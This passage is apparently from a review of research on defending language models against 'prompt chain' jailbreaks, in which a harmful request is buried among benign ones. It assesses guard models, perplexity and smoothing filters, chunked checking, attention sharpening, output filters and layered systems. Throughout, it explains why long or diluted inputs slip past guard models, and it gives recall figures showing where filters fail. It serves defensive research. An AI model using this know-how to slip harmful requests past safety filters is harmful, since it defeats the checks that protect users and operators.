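The paper doesn't give the total number of prompts for each count. The test set has 100 harmful requests, so the counts are probably percentages.

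OpenAI's moderation tool is a classifier that checks text against 11 categories, including violence, hate and harassment. The benign items in a chain match none of these. The harmful item may not match any either, because a politely worded question about committing fraud contains no hate or violence. Saiem and colleagues don't report how many of the same requests the tool flags when they stand alone. If it misses most of those too, the low counts are little evidence about the effect of chaining.

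A perplexity filter measures how improbable a text is as language. A language model reads the text and gives each token a probability, based on the tokens before it. For a text of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n)

A perplexity of 3.5 means the model gave the tokens a geometric average probability of about 29%. Gibberish has a far higher perplexity, so the filter works well against optimised suffixes. Averaging over a long text can hide a short burst of gibberish, though. If 480 tokens of fluent text have a perplexity of 2.7 and a 20-token suffix has one of 22,000, the perplexity of the whole text is only 3.9. For this reason, the filter can also check a text in slices. Slicing doesn't help against a prompt chain, because the harmful item is as fluent as the items around it.

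Saiem and colleagues set the perplexity filter's threshold at 3.5, which they describe as a tight upper bound, after measuring their own chains. This almost guarantees that the chains pass. A fair test would first set the threshold to give an acceptable false-alarm rate on ordinary messages, then run the chains. The chains would probably still pass, since perplexity measures how predictable a text is rather than how harmful, but the reported counts aren't evidence that they would.

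SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each, has the chat model answer every copy and combines the answers by a vote. It isn't strictly a filter, because the model has to answer first. Optimised suffixes depend on their exact tokens, so a few changed characters often break them. Saiem and colleagues used five copies and changed 5% of the characters. Plain English usually stays readable with that many typing errors, so the model can still follow the harmful item. The changes may also make its answers to ordinary questions worse.

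SmoothLLM's counts are hard to interpret without knowing how many chains it was tested on. On Llama 3 with no defence, 12 or 13 of the 100 question-and-answer chains failed, depending on the judge, yet SmoothLLM flagged only two. Perhaps most of those failures weren't refusals, or perhaps Saiem and colleagues tested SmoothLLM only on chains that had succeeded without it. Four or nine of the 100 game chains failed without a defence, depending on the judge, and SmoothLLM flagged 19. If that count is out of 100, SmoothLLM stopped at least ten chains that had worked without it. The paper doesn't explain why the game was so much easier to stop.

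Unlike these three defences, guard models are language models trained to decide whether a request is harmful, so they should be much better at recognising a fluent harmful request.

### How longer text affects guard models

A guard model can miss a harmful item that falls beyond its input limit, because that text goes unchecked unless the operator splits the message. Most guard models can process only 1,024 or 2,048 tokens at once, according to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), and Prompt Guard 2 can process 512, according to *AprielGuard* (Kasundra, Praharaj and colleagues, 2025). The chains that Kim and colleagues tested on Llama-3.1-8B averaged 906 tokens, so many of them would be too long for Prompt Guard 2.

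Guard models also miss harmful text that they read. Chen and colleagues measured this with a benchmark of 30,400 texts, 17,600 of them unsafe. They took short prompts and answers already labelled safe or unsafe from 17 safety test sets and placed each one in neutral text from English Wikipedia. They first removed any Wikipedia passage that at least one of a group of guard models labelled unsafe. The finished texts have eight lengths, from about 250 to 32,000 words, and the labelled text appears at one of five positions. A guard model should give the whole text the same label as the short text it contains.

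The benchmark's results cover 15 guard models, though two of these are the strict and loose modes of models already counted, so there are 13 different models. Unsafe recall for some of them was:

| Guard model | 250 words | 1,000 words | 4,000 words | 32,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 91.9% | 89.2% | 87.0% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (strict) | 87.9% | 84.6% | 80.0% | 33.5% |
| WildGuard | 86.4% | 76.3% | 13.7% | 0.1% |
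| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 83.7% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 68.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1% | 37.7% | 25.9% | 14.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 55.5% | 25.1% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| ShieldGemma | 41.5% | 21.6% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Average of all 13 models | 76.0% | 63.7% | 44.9% | 25.1% |

Every model detected a smaller share of unsafe text at 32,000 words than at 250, but the drops varied widely. At 4,000 words, PolyGuard's detection rate had fallen by 5 percentage points and WildGuard's by 73.

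Safe recall, the share of safe texts that a guard model labels safe, rose by only 1.3 points on average across the 15 sets of results. But it fell for four models, because they often produced no readable label for the longest texts and Chen and colleagues counted each such case as an error. The other nine became more likely to label any text safe as the text got longer, so their safe recall rose. At 32,000 words, ShieldGemma labelled every text safe, which gave it a safe recall of 100% and an unsafe recall of zero.

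The shift towards "safe" is consistent with dilution, because the neutral text around the harmful passage is itself safe. If long texts merely confused them, the guard models should make more mistakes in both directions.

The control in which copies of the unsafe text fill the whole length also suggests that dilution lowers recall. Average unsafe recall fell by 17.9 points with the copies, from 85.4% to 67.5%, compared with 50.9 points with neutral text. The 33-point difference, about two thirds of the total drop, is a rough estimate of the effect of dilution, because the copies also repeat the evidence of harm.

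Length seems to matter more in extremely long prompts. Chen and colleagues also tested six of the guard models on many-shot prompts, in which the invented exchanges are themselves harmful, so benign text doesn't dilute the harmful content. Average unsafe recall still fell from 93.3% to 39.4% as the prompts became 16 times longer. Formatting failures caused part of the drop. One guard model detected only 10.6% of the many-shot prompts, mostly because it didn't produce a readable label.

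### From attention to the verdict

To find out how dilution produces a wrong label, Chen and colleagues examined six guard models at the last position of the input, just before the model outputs its label. They measured the share of attention on the unsafe text (averaged over all heads and layers), the difference between the scores for the two labels, and the label the model gave.

As the texts grew longer, the unsafe text lost most of its share of attention to the neutral text. The share on the fixed parts of the prompt, such as the guard model's instructions, fell slightly in most models. When copies of the unsafe text filled the whole length, its share was higher at 32,000 words than at 250.

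The second quantity is the margin:

margin = score for "unsafe" − score for "safe"

The guard model labels a text unsafe if the margin, its score for "unsafe" minus its score for "safe", is positive. Because softmax turns scores into probabilities, a margin of 2 makes "unsafe" about 7.4 times as probable as "safe", and a margin of −0.5 makes it 0.6 times as probable. With neutral text, the average margin shrank in all six models, and in several of them the margins of many unsafe texts fell below zero. With repeated unsafe text, the margins did not generally decline.

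A guard model's attention to the harmful text can therefore fall a lot without changing its verdict, as long as the margin stays above zero. A request that the model barely recognises as harmful may need only a little benign text around it to pass. This could be one reason why models with high recall on short texts, such as PolyGuard, kept it for longer as the text grew, although WildGuard's recall also started high and then collapsed.

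Attention, margin and recall all fell as the text got longer, so they would correlate even if none affected the others. Chen and colleagues therefore calculated partial correlations, which remove the part of a correlation that a third quantity (here, the logarithm of length) can account for. They used 48 data points, one for each of the six models at each of the eight lengths:

| Pair | Correlation | With length removed |
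|---|---|---|
| Attention share and margin | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Margin and unsafe recall | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Attention share and unsafe recall | 0.73 | 0.56 |

Length alone can't explain correlations this strong, but they could come largely from differences between the models. If one guard model attends more to unsafe text at every length and also detects more of it, attention and detection will correlate, even if changing the attention within that model wouldn't affect what it detects. Controlling for length doesn't rule this out. Chen and colleagues describe the result as consistent with a causal chain, not as proof of one.

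They also ran two interventions, both on texts of about 8,000 words or more. In the first, they hid all the neutral text, so the guard models could see only the unsafe text and their own instructions. Unsafe recall rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. In the second, they hid the unsafe text and left an equal amount of neutral text visible, and recall fell to 24.0%. So the improvement didn't come merely from having less text to read.

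Still, 24.0% is surprisingly high, because the guard models should have found almost nothing to flag with the unsafe text hidden. Either some information about the hidden text still affected the verdict through other positions, or hiding most of the input disturbed the models. As in Ben-Tov and colleagues' blocking experiments, hiding the neutral text both returns attention to the unsafe text and removes the neutral text's influence on the verdict.

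The second intervention separates these a little better. Chen and colleagues picked the 5% of heads that most consistently gave each unsafe token more attention than each neutral one. In those heads, they multiplied the attention weights on the unsafe text by 2, 4 or 8, then rescaled the weights to sum to 1. Recall rose by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points, respectively. The same change in randomly chosen heads lowered recall very slightly.

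This is some of the most direct evidence that attention on harmful text affects a safety decision, because the neutral text stayed visible and only the weights in a few heads changed. But the effect is small. Even an eightfold increase recovered only 6.4 points, compared with 22.4 from hiding the neutral text. The remaining heads may account for the difference, or the information in the neutral text may push the verdict towards "safe". The experiment didn't include any chat models.

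### What this means for chains

A prompt chain is much shorter than most of the texts in this benchmark. A chain of 906 tokens is roughly 700 words in English, so the results for 250 to 1,000 words are the most relevant. Over that range, average unsafe recall fell by 12 points. Llama Guard 3's recall fell from 66% to 38%, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard's fell only from 84% to 82%. Chains would probably be a serious problem for an operator who relies on Llama Guard 3, but might make little noticeable difference with GPT-OSS-SafeGuard.

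Being a reasoning model can't fully explain GPT-OSS-SafeGuard's result. GuardReasoner and NemotronReasoning also reason before they give a label, and they lost 10 and 17 points between 250 and 1,000 words, while PolyGuard, which doesn't reason, lost 3. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard is also the largest of the 13, with 20 billion parameters, and its developer may have trained it differently. These results show that attention dilution doesn't necessarily make a guard model fail at the length of a typical chain.

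However, a chain's length may understate how diluted its harmful request is. Requests in JailbreakBench average about 13 words, so one would make up around 2% of a 700-word chain. Chen and colleagues report that recall on unsafe prompts was 73.7% when the unsafe text made up at least half of the prompt and 31.7% when it made up less than 0.5%. If a guard model's errors depend mainly on this share, a short chain could be as hard to catch as a longer text with a proportionally longer harmful passage. But the texts with the lowest shares were generally also the longest, so these figures don't separate the effect of share from that of length.

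A request inside a Wikipedia passage stands out by its form, which might help a guard model detect it, whereas the harmful item in a chain looks like all the others. But a guard model might also treat a long encyclopedia passage as a document to summarise or discuss, and give less weight to a request inside it than to one in a list of requests.

Chen and colleagues partly addressed this by replacing the Wikipedia text with real conversations between users and chatbots. On 800 of the short texts, half of them unsafe, the average unsafe recall of six guard models fell from 68.7% at 250 words to 59.3% at 500 and 44.0% at 2,000. So the failure isn't specific to encyclopedia text, and it appears in inputs as long as a chain. Unlike a chain, though, the conversations include the chatbot's answers.

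The same six guard models were also tested on an existing attack that buries a harmful instruction in long benign text written for the purpose. Llama Guard 3 detected 60% of these prompts, which averaged about 4,600 words, but only 26% of unsafe texts at 4,000 words on the Wikipedia benchmark. The attack's harmful instructions came from a different test set and may have been more blatant, so a guard model's recall on one kind of long text doesn't reliably predict its recall on another.

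The only direct result for chains is from Kim and colleagues, who found that Llama Guard 4 misses more harmful requests as a chain gets longer. That fits its results here, where its recall fell by more than half between 250 and 1,000 words. Testing the more robust guard models on the same chains would be useful.

### Other tests of moderation on long inputs

A test with numbered lists is closer in form to a prompt chain. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) mixed harmful and harmless sentences from social media and Wikipedia comments, then asked three general-purpose models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to identify the harmful ones by number. The harmful sentences were hate speech, offensive language or toxic comments, and most of the tests used lists of 600 to 6,000 tokens.

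When harmless sentences were added to a fixed number of harmful ones, the models found a smaller share of the harmful sentences. Adding sentences also makes the list longer, so this result doesn't separate dilution from length. But the models also found a larger share when the proportion of harmful sentences rose from 5% to 50% and the length stayed fixed, which length can't explain. Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion by a different method, which makes it fairly convincing that the proportion of harmful text matters for models of this size.

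Some of the fall in recall may be a side effect of fewer false alarms, since a model that flags fewer harmless sentences will also miss some harmful ones. Given one sentence at a time, Llama 3 found 89% of the hate speech, but more than half of the sentences it flagged weren't hate speech. When the sentences came in a list, the share it flagged was much closer to the true share. Lower recall would still be a problem for an input filter, because a chain succeeds if the filter misses a single item.

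Both teams also found that position in the text affects detection, but in different ways. In Chen and colleagues' tests on prompts, the difference between positions grew with length, from 7 points at 250 words to 31 at 16,000. Neither team's explanation accounts for both patterns.

Not every test found that guard models catch less in longer inputs. Kasundra and colleagues trained AprielGuard, a guard model with 8 billion parameters, on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. They tested it on 282 long texts, such as incident reports and multi-turn conversations, after inserting harmful content into about half of them. It caught 96% of the harmful texts and wrongly flagged 1% of the safe ones. On public test sets, most of which use much shorter texts, it caught 89% of the harmful ones.

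This suggests that training on long inputs can prevent the problem, but the evidence is limited. The developer wrote the test, and the inserted content may have been easy to spot or similar to the training data. Kasundra and colleagues didn't run the test on any other guard model or on a version of AprielGuard trained only on short texts. When AprielGuard wrote out its reasoning first, its recall on the long texts fell to 78%, which also suggests that reasoning isn't a dependable remedy.

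AprielGuard's instructions also describe a "sandwich attack", essentially a prompt chain in which a user places a malicious question between harmless ones. A guard model that checks for this pattern could flag a message for its structure even if the harmful item seems minor. It could also raise false alarms, because ordinary batches of questions have much the same structure. Kasundra and colleagues report no separate result for sandwich attacks.

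The strongest evidence against a general weakness in input filters comes from larger and newer models. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems as input filters, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same 100 JailbreakBench requests that Kim and colleagues put in chains. Without added text, the systems flagged between 79% and 89% of the requests. Adding 1,000 to 16,000 tokens of benign text got at most 5% of the flagged requests through. Five of the six systems changed between 4.0% and 8.6% of their decisions when they received the same input again, so an effect of 5% may be only noise.

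Li and colleagues warn that this result is weaker than it looks. They meant to compare requests that one of the systems barely flagged with requests it flagged clearly, but the supposedly borderline requests turned out to be further from the decision boundary than the others. If most of the tested requests were clear cases, the added text could have lowered the systems' scores without changing their decisions, just as a guard model's margin can shrink without crossing zero. The systems were also asked whether the message was a jailbreak attempt, and a harmful request inside thousands of tokens of unrelated text may look like one.

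Even so, 16,000 tokens is many times the length of the chains that Kim and colleagues tested, and most of the small guard models did much worse on far shorter texts. Larger models may be better at finding a harmful request, or the more specific questions that Li and colleagues asked them may have helped. No system appears in both Li and colleagues' padding test and the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, so we can't tell from these results which explanation is right.

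## Separate checks, sharper attention and output screening

If a guard model misses a harmful request because of the harmless text around it, an operator could check smaller pieces of the message, change how the guard model divides its attention, or check the answer. Researchers have tested all three defences, but mostly on jailbreaks other than prompt chains, and mostly against attackers who didn't know about the defence.

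### Checking a message in pieces

Chen and colleagues propose chunked detection, which cuts a text into non-overlapping pieces of equal length (64, 128, 256 or 512 words). It has the guard model check each piece separately and labels the whole text unsafe if any piece is unsafe.

A 13-word harmful request makes up about 2% of a 700-word chain but about 10% of a 128-word piece, so it competes with a much smaller amount of harmless text. However, cutting the chain into 128-word pieces would split about 9% of 13-word requests, and each part might look harmless. Cutting only between requests would avoid this problem if the system can tell where each one begins.

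Every extra piece is another chance for a false alarm. If the guard model wrongly flags a harmless piece with probability p, and its errors on different pieces are independent, the false-alarm rate for a message of n harmless pieces is:

false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the guard model wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, a harmless message of 10 pieces has a 9.6% chance of a false alarm, and one of 32 pieces has a 27.5% chance. To keep the chance at 1% for 10 pieces, the guard model could wrongly flag only about one harmless piece in a thousand.

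Chen and colleagues measured both the benefit and the cost, averaged over six guard models. Their main score is F1, which combines unsafe recall with precision, the share of flagged texts that really are unsafe. With 128-word pieces, the results were:

| Text length | Pieces | F1, whole text | F1, in pieces | False alarms, in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 words | 2 | 82.7 | 81.9 | 17.8% |
| 1,000 words | 8 | 73.8 | 79.9 | 24.9% |
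| 4,000 words | 32 | 59.8 | 79.8 | 35.2% |
| 32,000 words | 256 | 40.2 | 77.4 | 57.7% |

Splitting almost removes the effect of length on F1, but at 32,000 words the guard models flag more than half of the safe texts. F1 overstates how well this would work in practice, because 58% of the benchmark's texts are unsafe and most real messages are not. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 messages are unsafe and the false-alarm rate is 24.9%. The system would flag about 2,500 harmless messages and catch at most 100 harmful ones. Ordinary messages should cause fewer false alarms, since many of the benchmark's safe texts come from test sets written to look harmful. Even without splitting, the same guard models wrongly flagged about 16% of the safe texts at 1,000 words.

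The false-alarm rate also rose more slowly than the formula predicts. With 256-word pieces, it was 14.2% for a text of one piece and 20.8% for a text of four. Independent errors at 14.2% per piece would have given 45.9%. The rise was probably smaller because only one of the four pieces contained the safe test text, and the others were Wikipedia passages that Chen and colleagues had already filtered with guard models. In a real batch of questions, any piece could contain something borderline, so the rate would probably rise faster.

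The full version of the defence checks the whole text first and splits it only if the guard model labels it safe. The size of the pieces depends on the text's length and on whether it is a prompt or an answer. Average F1 on held-out texts rose from 64.9 to 82.0, but false alarms also rose, from 16.9% to 29.4%. The guard models processed about twice as many tokens for texts of 1,000 words and nearly three times as many for texts of 32,000 words.

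Weak guard models gained the most from the extra checks. Llama Guard 3's F1 rose from 50.0 to 77.4, and its recall on an attack that hides a harmful instruction in long text rose from 60.3% to 99.3%. PolyGuard, which loses little recall in texts of up to 4,000 words, gained nothing on average across five test sets. An operator who already has a robust guard model would therefore gain little from running the extra checks.

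A guard model that checks each item separately will miss a harmful task that an attacker has divided into innocent-looking steps. It may also be unable to judge an item that depends on the one before it, such as a request for "the same, but in more detail". It can make the opposite error too, and flag a violent sentence from a history lesson as a threat because it can't see the rest of the lesson. Checking the whole text first helps catch harm that comes from the combination of steps, but only in messages short enough for the guard model to judge reliably.

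This defence should work better against prompt chains than against most attacks, because the harmful request appears in full in one place in a chain. But Chen and colleagues didn't test it against chains, or against attackers who knew that the system would split their messages.

### Raising attention on the harmful text

Attention sharpening keeps the text whole and changes the attention weights. It divides each score by a temperature T, a number below 1, before the softmax step:

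weight on token i = exp(score of token i / T) / [exp(score of token 1 / T) + … + exp(score of token n / T)]

A smaller T widens the gaps between the scores, which gives the highest-scoring tokens a larger share. In the earlier example, 20 harmful tokens competed with 980 benign tokens that each had a score of 0. Halving the temperature has a different effect depending on the harmful tokens' own score:

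| Score of each harmful token | Harmful share at T = 1 | Harmful share at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 53% |
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| −1 | 0.7% | 0.3% |

So sharpening only amplifies existing differences between a head's attention scores. It has no effect when all the scores are equal, and it makes dilution worse in a head that gives the benign tokens higher scores.

Chen and colleagues address this by sharpening only the heads in a guard model that attend more to harmful text, which they select using the method from their earlier intervention. These heads still attend more to harmful text when the input is long, so lowering their temperature should shift further attention towards it. Finding the heads requires texts with the harmful passage marked, but the system doesn't need marked texts once it is running.

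In their full system, which again checks the unmodified text first, sharpening raised average F1 from 64.9 to 76.4. Splitting gave a larger gain, but with sharpening, false alarms rose only to 21.9%, and the guard models processed about 1.5 to 1.8 times as many tokens as in a single check. On two sets of long answers, sharpening lowered the false-alarm rate, from 26.3% to 20.4% and from 24.9% to 15.8%.

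Splitting has a clear advantage only in long texts. At 32,000 words, splitting had an F1 of 78.1 at its best setting, and sharpening had 56.2 at its best. At 1,000 words, slightly longer than a typical chain, the scores were 79.9 and 80.4. Sharpening is therefore probably the better choice for chains if the operator can change the guard model's internals. An operator who can only query the model can use only splitting.

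Hu and colleagues apply sharpening to the chat model itself, in every head. Their version leaves the total attention on the user's prompt unchanged and redistributes it within the prompt. They collected jailbreaks that had already succeeded on each of four open models, using optimised suffixes, many-shot prompts and two methods that rewrite the prompt. The undefended success rate is therefore 1.00 by construction. They compared sharpening with two existing defences:

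| Defence | Attack success | Answer quality | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 83.2 | None |
| Attention sharpening | 0.51 | 80.7 | None |
| Token Highlighter | 0.48 | 82.9 | One extra forward and one backward pass |
| SmoothLLM | 0.29 | 66.1 | 20 copies of the prompt |

Answer quality is the percentage of 805 ordinary instructions for which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to an older model's. Token Highlighter uses gradients to find the tokens that contribute most to a jailbreak, then weakens their vectors before the model processes them.

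Token Highlighter did slightly better than sharpening on both averages, so sharpening's advantage is that it needs no extra computation. SmoothLLM blocked the most attacks but badly damaged the answers. Hu and colleagues meant to tune the two rival defences to match the attack success rate of their own, but even the mildest SmoothLLM setting they tried, which changed 12.5% of characters, blocked far more attacks. A milder setting might have preserved more of the answer quality.

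The averages also combine very different results. With sharpening, attack success was 0.28 on Gemma-2-9B and 0.75 on Mistral-7B. Hu and colleagues chose the temperature separately for each model to balance safety and quality, so an operator would have to repeat that tuning for every new model.

A lower success rate could mean that sharpening returned attention to the harmful request. It could also mean, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, that attention concentrated on the text around the request and the model lost track of what the attacker wanted. Either would count as a successful defence, but in an ordinary batch of questions the second would make the model skip or misread items it should answer. The quality test wouldn't reveal this, because it uses separate instructions.

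They also found that as SmoothLLM and Token Highlighter were made stronger, attention on the harmful request rose and fewer attacks succeeded. This fits their account, but both defences also damage the text that made the jailbreak work, which could lower the success rate even if the rise in attention had no effect.

Sharpening is one of the few defences here that researchers tested against an attacker who could adapt. Hu and colleagues ran the search for a suffix directly on the defended models. The attack's average success rate was 0.42 without the defence, 0.34 at a temperature of 0.4 and 0.23 at 0.2. Sharpening mostly helped weaker models. Success fell from 0.63 to 0.11 on Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 0.11 to 0.09 on Llama-3.1-8B, where it was already low. They didn't test sharpening against prompt chains. If the benign items of a chain score about as high as the harmful one, the worked example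 suggests that sharpening would do little.

### Scattered attention and plain reminders

Pu and colleagues try to detect jailbreaks by how widely the model's attention is spread. They measure the spread with entropy:

entropy = −(α₁ log α₁ + α₂ log α₂ + … + αₙ log αₙ)

Here α₁ to αₙ are a head's attention weights on the n tokens. The entropy is 0 if all the attention is on one token and 1.39 if it is split equally among four. The defence combines the average entropy over all heads with a similar sum over the positions in the prompt. When the score is above a threshold, the system adds a warning to look for harmful parts before answering.

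Attention entropy depends on the length of the text as well as on how evenly attention is spread. Equal attention on 100 tokens gives an entropy of 4.6, and equal attention on 1,000 tokens gives 6.9. A long, harmless batch of questions could therefore score high just because it is long. Pu and colleagues adjust for the number of tokens, but dividing by that number would overcorrect, because the two values would become 0.046 and 0.007 and the longer text would score lower. Dividing by the logarithm of the number of tokens would give 1 in both cases.

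Their test used nine attacks on three open models, with GPT-4o as the judge. The average success rates were:

| Defence | Llama2-7B | Llama2-13B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% | 45.0% | 42.0% |
| Plain reminder | 3.4% | 3.2% | 1.4% |
| SafeDecoding | 2.0% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| Entropy score and warning | 1.7% | 1.8% | 1.0% |

The plain reminder tells the model to answer responsibly, whatever the prompt. SafeDecoding trains a second version of the model on refusals and uses it to guide the answer. (One of the nine undefended rates for Llama2-7B is 84.2% in this comparison but 64.2% elsewhere in the paper. With the lower value, the undefended average would be 42.4%.)

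On Llama2-7B, the reminder accounts for 41.2 of the 42.9 points by which the full defence lowered the success rate. Measuring attention can explain at most the other 1.7 points, and perhaps none of them, because the two defences also use different wording. Pu and colleagues could have tested this by adding their own warning to every prompt without measuring attention. If that had worked just as well, the only benefit of the entropy score would be to keep the warning off ordinary prompts. That benefit is uncertain too, because they don't report how many ordinary prompts got the warning or how it affected the answers.

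Reminders don't always work this well. Luo and Han found that a reminder lowered attack success by 18.1% on average, compared with 92% in Pu and colleagues' test on Llama2-7B. When examples of refusals were added before the reminder, attack success fell by 30.5%, but answer quality fell by 13.9%.

Two differences probably explain much of this gap. Luo and Han counted a request as a success if any of up to 80 attempts worked, so the rate could stay high even if a reminder stopped most attempts. They also measured the defences on GPT-3.5 and Vicuna. Vicuna complied with 94% of the unmodified requests within 36 tries, so it had little tendency to refuse that a reminder could strengthen.

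Luo and Han's five test attacks include the chains from *SequentialBreak*. Pu and colleagues didn't test plain chains, but they did test a similar attack of their own, which hides a request among nested tasks. The entropy defence cut that attack's success rate on Llama2-7B from 97.5% to 4.0%, and the plain reminder cut it to 5.0%. They didn't let the attacker adapt to either defence.

### Checking the answer

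A compliant answer has to contain the harmful content and is usually longer than the request. If a model gives ten items equal space, the answer to the harmful one makes up 10% of the response, even if the harmful request was only 2% of the prompt. Dilution should therefore affect an output filter less than an input filter, as long as the model answers the harmful item about as fully as the others.

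Chen and colleagues' results give this some support. When unsafe text made up at least half of the input, guard models detected 83.5% of unsafe answers and 73.7% of unsafe prompts. When it made up less than 0.5%, they detected 33.6% of the answers and 31.7% of the prompts, a much smaller gap. The prompts and answers come from partly different test sets, which may explain some of the difference.

Many output filters also read the prompt, and some answers, such as "yes, about twice a day", can't be judged without it. But when the prompt is a chain, including it puts all of the benign items back into the text that the guard model reads. A system could instead match each question with its own answer and check each pair separately. It could then withhold one answer and deliver the rest, whereas Luo and Han's output filters reject the entire conversation. The false-alarm formula would apply to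 the pairs as it does to pieces of a prompt.

Luo and Han's tests are the most useful evidence on how output filters handle chains, although their results for the defences are averages over five attacks, of which chains were only one. They first ran attacks on six undefended models. With up to 36 tries per request, the *SequentialBreak* chains succeeded on 92.5% of JailbreakBench requests on average, the highest rate among 19 attacks. Without modification, 34.3% of the requests succeeded with the same number of tries allowed, a control missing from the main text of the original study. On Claude Sonnet 4, the rates were 60% with the chains and 6% without them.

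On Vicuna, trying each of three chains once gave an average success rate of 51.7%, but 36 tries gave 100%. Vicuna is a poor model for studying chains because it answered nearly all of the requests without a chain.

In these tests, WildGuard reduced attack success by 79.9% when it checked the prompt and by 70.8% when it checked the exchange. Answers may still be easier to judge than prompts, because repeated tries put an output filter at a disadvantage. The chains come in only three versions, and a guard model that rejects a prompt once will normally reject it every time. But the chat model can give a different answer on every try, and the attack succeeds if the output filter misses a single harmful one. A filter with an independent 90% chance of catching each harmful answer would catch ten out of ten only 35% of the time.

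WildGuard lowered the quality of ordinary answers by 6.8% when it checked the exchange, compared with 9.6% when it checked only the prompt. One likely reason is that a harmless answer can show that a suspicious-looking question was fine.

Using two output filters also helped. Llama Guard 3 reduced attack success by 67.0% alone and by 83.7% together with WildGuard. Another guard model, YuFeng-XGuard, reduced it by only 15.8% alone, so how much protection a filter gives depends heavily on which one is used.

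### Reading the model's own activations

An operator could also filter messages with activation probes like those Kim and colleagues used to study why chains work. A simple probe multiplies the activation vector at one position by a fixed set of weights and turns the result into a probability. The chat model already computes these activations, so a probe needs far less computation than a separate guard model. The operator needs access to the model's internals, which a company running its own model has.

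Kim and colleagues' results suggest that where a filter measures harmfulness matters most, because the harmfulness score was high at the end of the harmful question but low at the end of long chains. A filter that checked only the last position would miss most of these chains, while one that checked the end of every question could catch them.

Reading more positions brings back false alarms. If the probe wrongly flagged 1% of harmless questions, a batch of ten would again have a 9.6% chance of a false alarm. Checking each of 906 tokens would raise that chance to 60%, even with an error rate of only 0.1% per token, if the errors were independent. Neighbouring tokens have similar activations, so the real rate would be lower, but the threshold would still have to be much stricter than for a single reading.

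Kim and colleagues trained their probes on single requests, so the error rate on harmless questions inside a chain could differ a lot from the rate in training. An operator would need to measure that rate on ordinary batches of questions before using a probe to block messages. The scores also come from one small model.

### Several defences in one system

If defences miss different attacks, combining them should stop more attacks than any one can. Luo and Han recommend three combinations, depending on what the operator values most:

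| Combination | Cut in attack success | Change in answer quality | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two guard models on the prompt | 86.7% | −9.6% | None |
| Two on the prompt, two on the exchange | 94.6% | −7.8% | 0.48 seconds |
| Two on the prompt, a reminder, three on the exchange | 97.4% | −9.2% | 2.16 seconds |

The middle combination offers the best balance for most uses. It lowers answer quality less than two input guards alone do, because it checks the prompt with a different pair of guard models. But its four guard models total about 35 billion parameters, several times as many as some of the chat models they protect.

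The input and output guards seem to miss some of the same requests. In the middle combination, the two input guards alone reduced attack success by 82.3%, and the two output guards alone reduced it by 83.7%. If their misses were unrelated, using all four would leave about 2.9% of the original success (17.7% of 16.3%). The measured remainder was 5.4%, nearly twice as much. The comparison is rough because the figures are averages over several attacks and models. Such overlap would make another guard model with similar training less helpful than its own score suggests.

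The combinations also worked on newer models and a larger set of 200 requests. The smallest combination reduced attack success by 90.4% on GPT-5.4-mini and 84.8% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and the largest by 100% and 96.3%. The drawback is the false alarms described earlier, though Luo and Han say the rejected prompts were extreme cases, such as questions about a fictional character's credit card.

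*DOUBTPROBE* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks the prompt in two ways. One check asks a language model directly whether the prompt is harmful. The other has a model extract the prompt's contents into a structured summary, rebuild the request from that summary alone, and compare the result with the original. If important information is lost, the system treats this as a sign that something was hidden in the prompt.

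Average attack success fell from 23.7% to 3.3%, with false alarms on 1.9% of harmless requests. The checks run while the chat model writes its answer, and the system holds the answer until they finish, so the delay depends on whether the checks or the answer takes longer.

The comparison step worked best on prompts whose structure hides the request. Attack success fell from 15.2% to 0.1% on prompts that disguise requests as code, but only from 29.3% to 10.0% on a set of attacks from JailbreakBench. A plain chain doesn't hide the request, so a good summary would list the harmful item along with the others, and the rebuilt prompt would match the original. The direct check would probably have to catch it. In the main test, that check uses a 72-billion-parameter model, which may be less vulnerable to dilution than a small guard model, but the attack sets in these results don't focus on chains.

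### Attackers who know the defence

The value of these results depends on what the attacker knows. *AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of attacker: one who doesn't know a defence exists, one who knows it exists but not its details, and one who knows the exact rule and can revise the attack against it.

Their own defence inserts punctuation into the prompt at points set by a rule that an evolutionary search found. It needs only one altered copy of the prompt, whereas SmoothLLM needs several. On 33 open models and 22 types of attack, the most common score for harmful compliance fell from 10 out of 10 to 2. The average score for answers to harmless questions fell only from 8.62 to 8.35. These questions were short and asked one at a time, so the effect on long batches is unknown.

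Reš and colleagues recommend the method as one layer among several. They tested it only against attackers who were unaware of it, and they make no claim about those who do know the rule. Some highly harmful answers still got through in their tests. The method would probably be less effective against a plain prompt chain than against an optimised suffix, because a fluent question stays readable with some stray punctuation in it.

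Most of the other results also assume an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. Luo and Han chose their five attacks because they succeeded on undefended models, and acknowledge that this could miss attacks aimed at a particular defence. Besides Hu and colleagues, only Yin and colleagues report tests with adaptive attacks.

This gap could matter a great deal for chains, because Kim and colleagues' success rate on Phi-4 depended heavily on the kind of harmless question in the chain. A defence that stops one fixed set of chains may therefore fail against another, and an attacker who can see which messages get through could easily find out whether it does.
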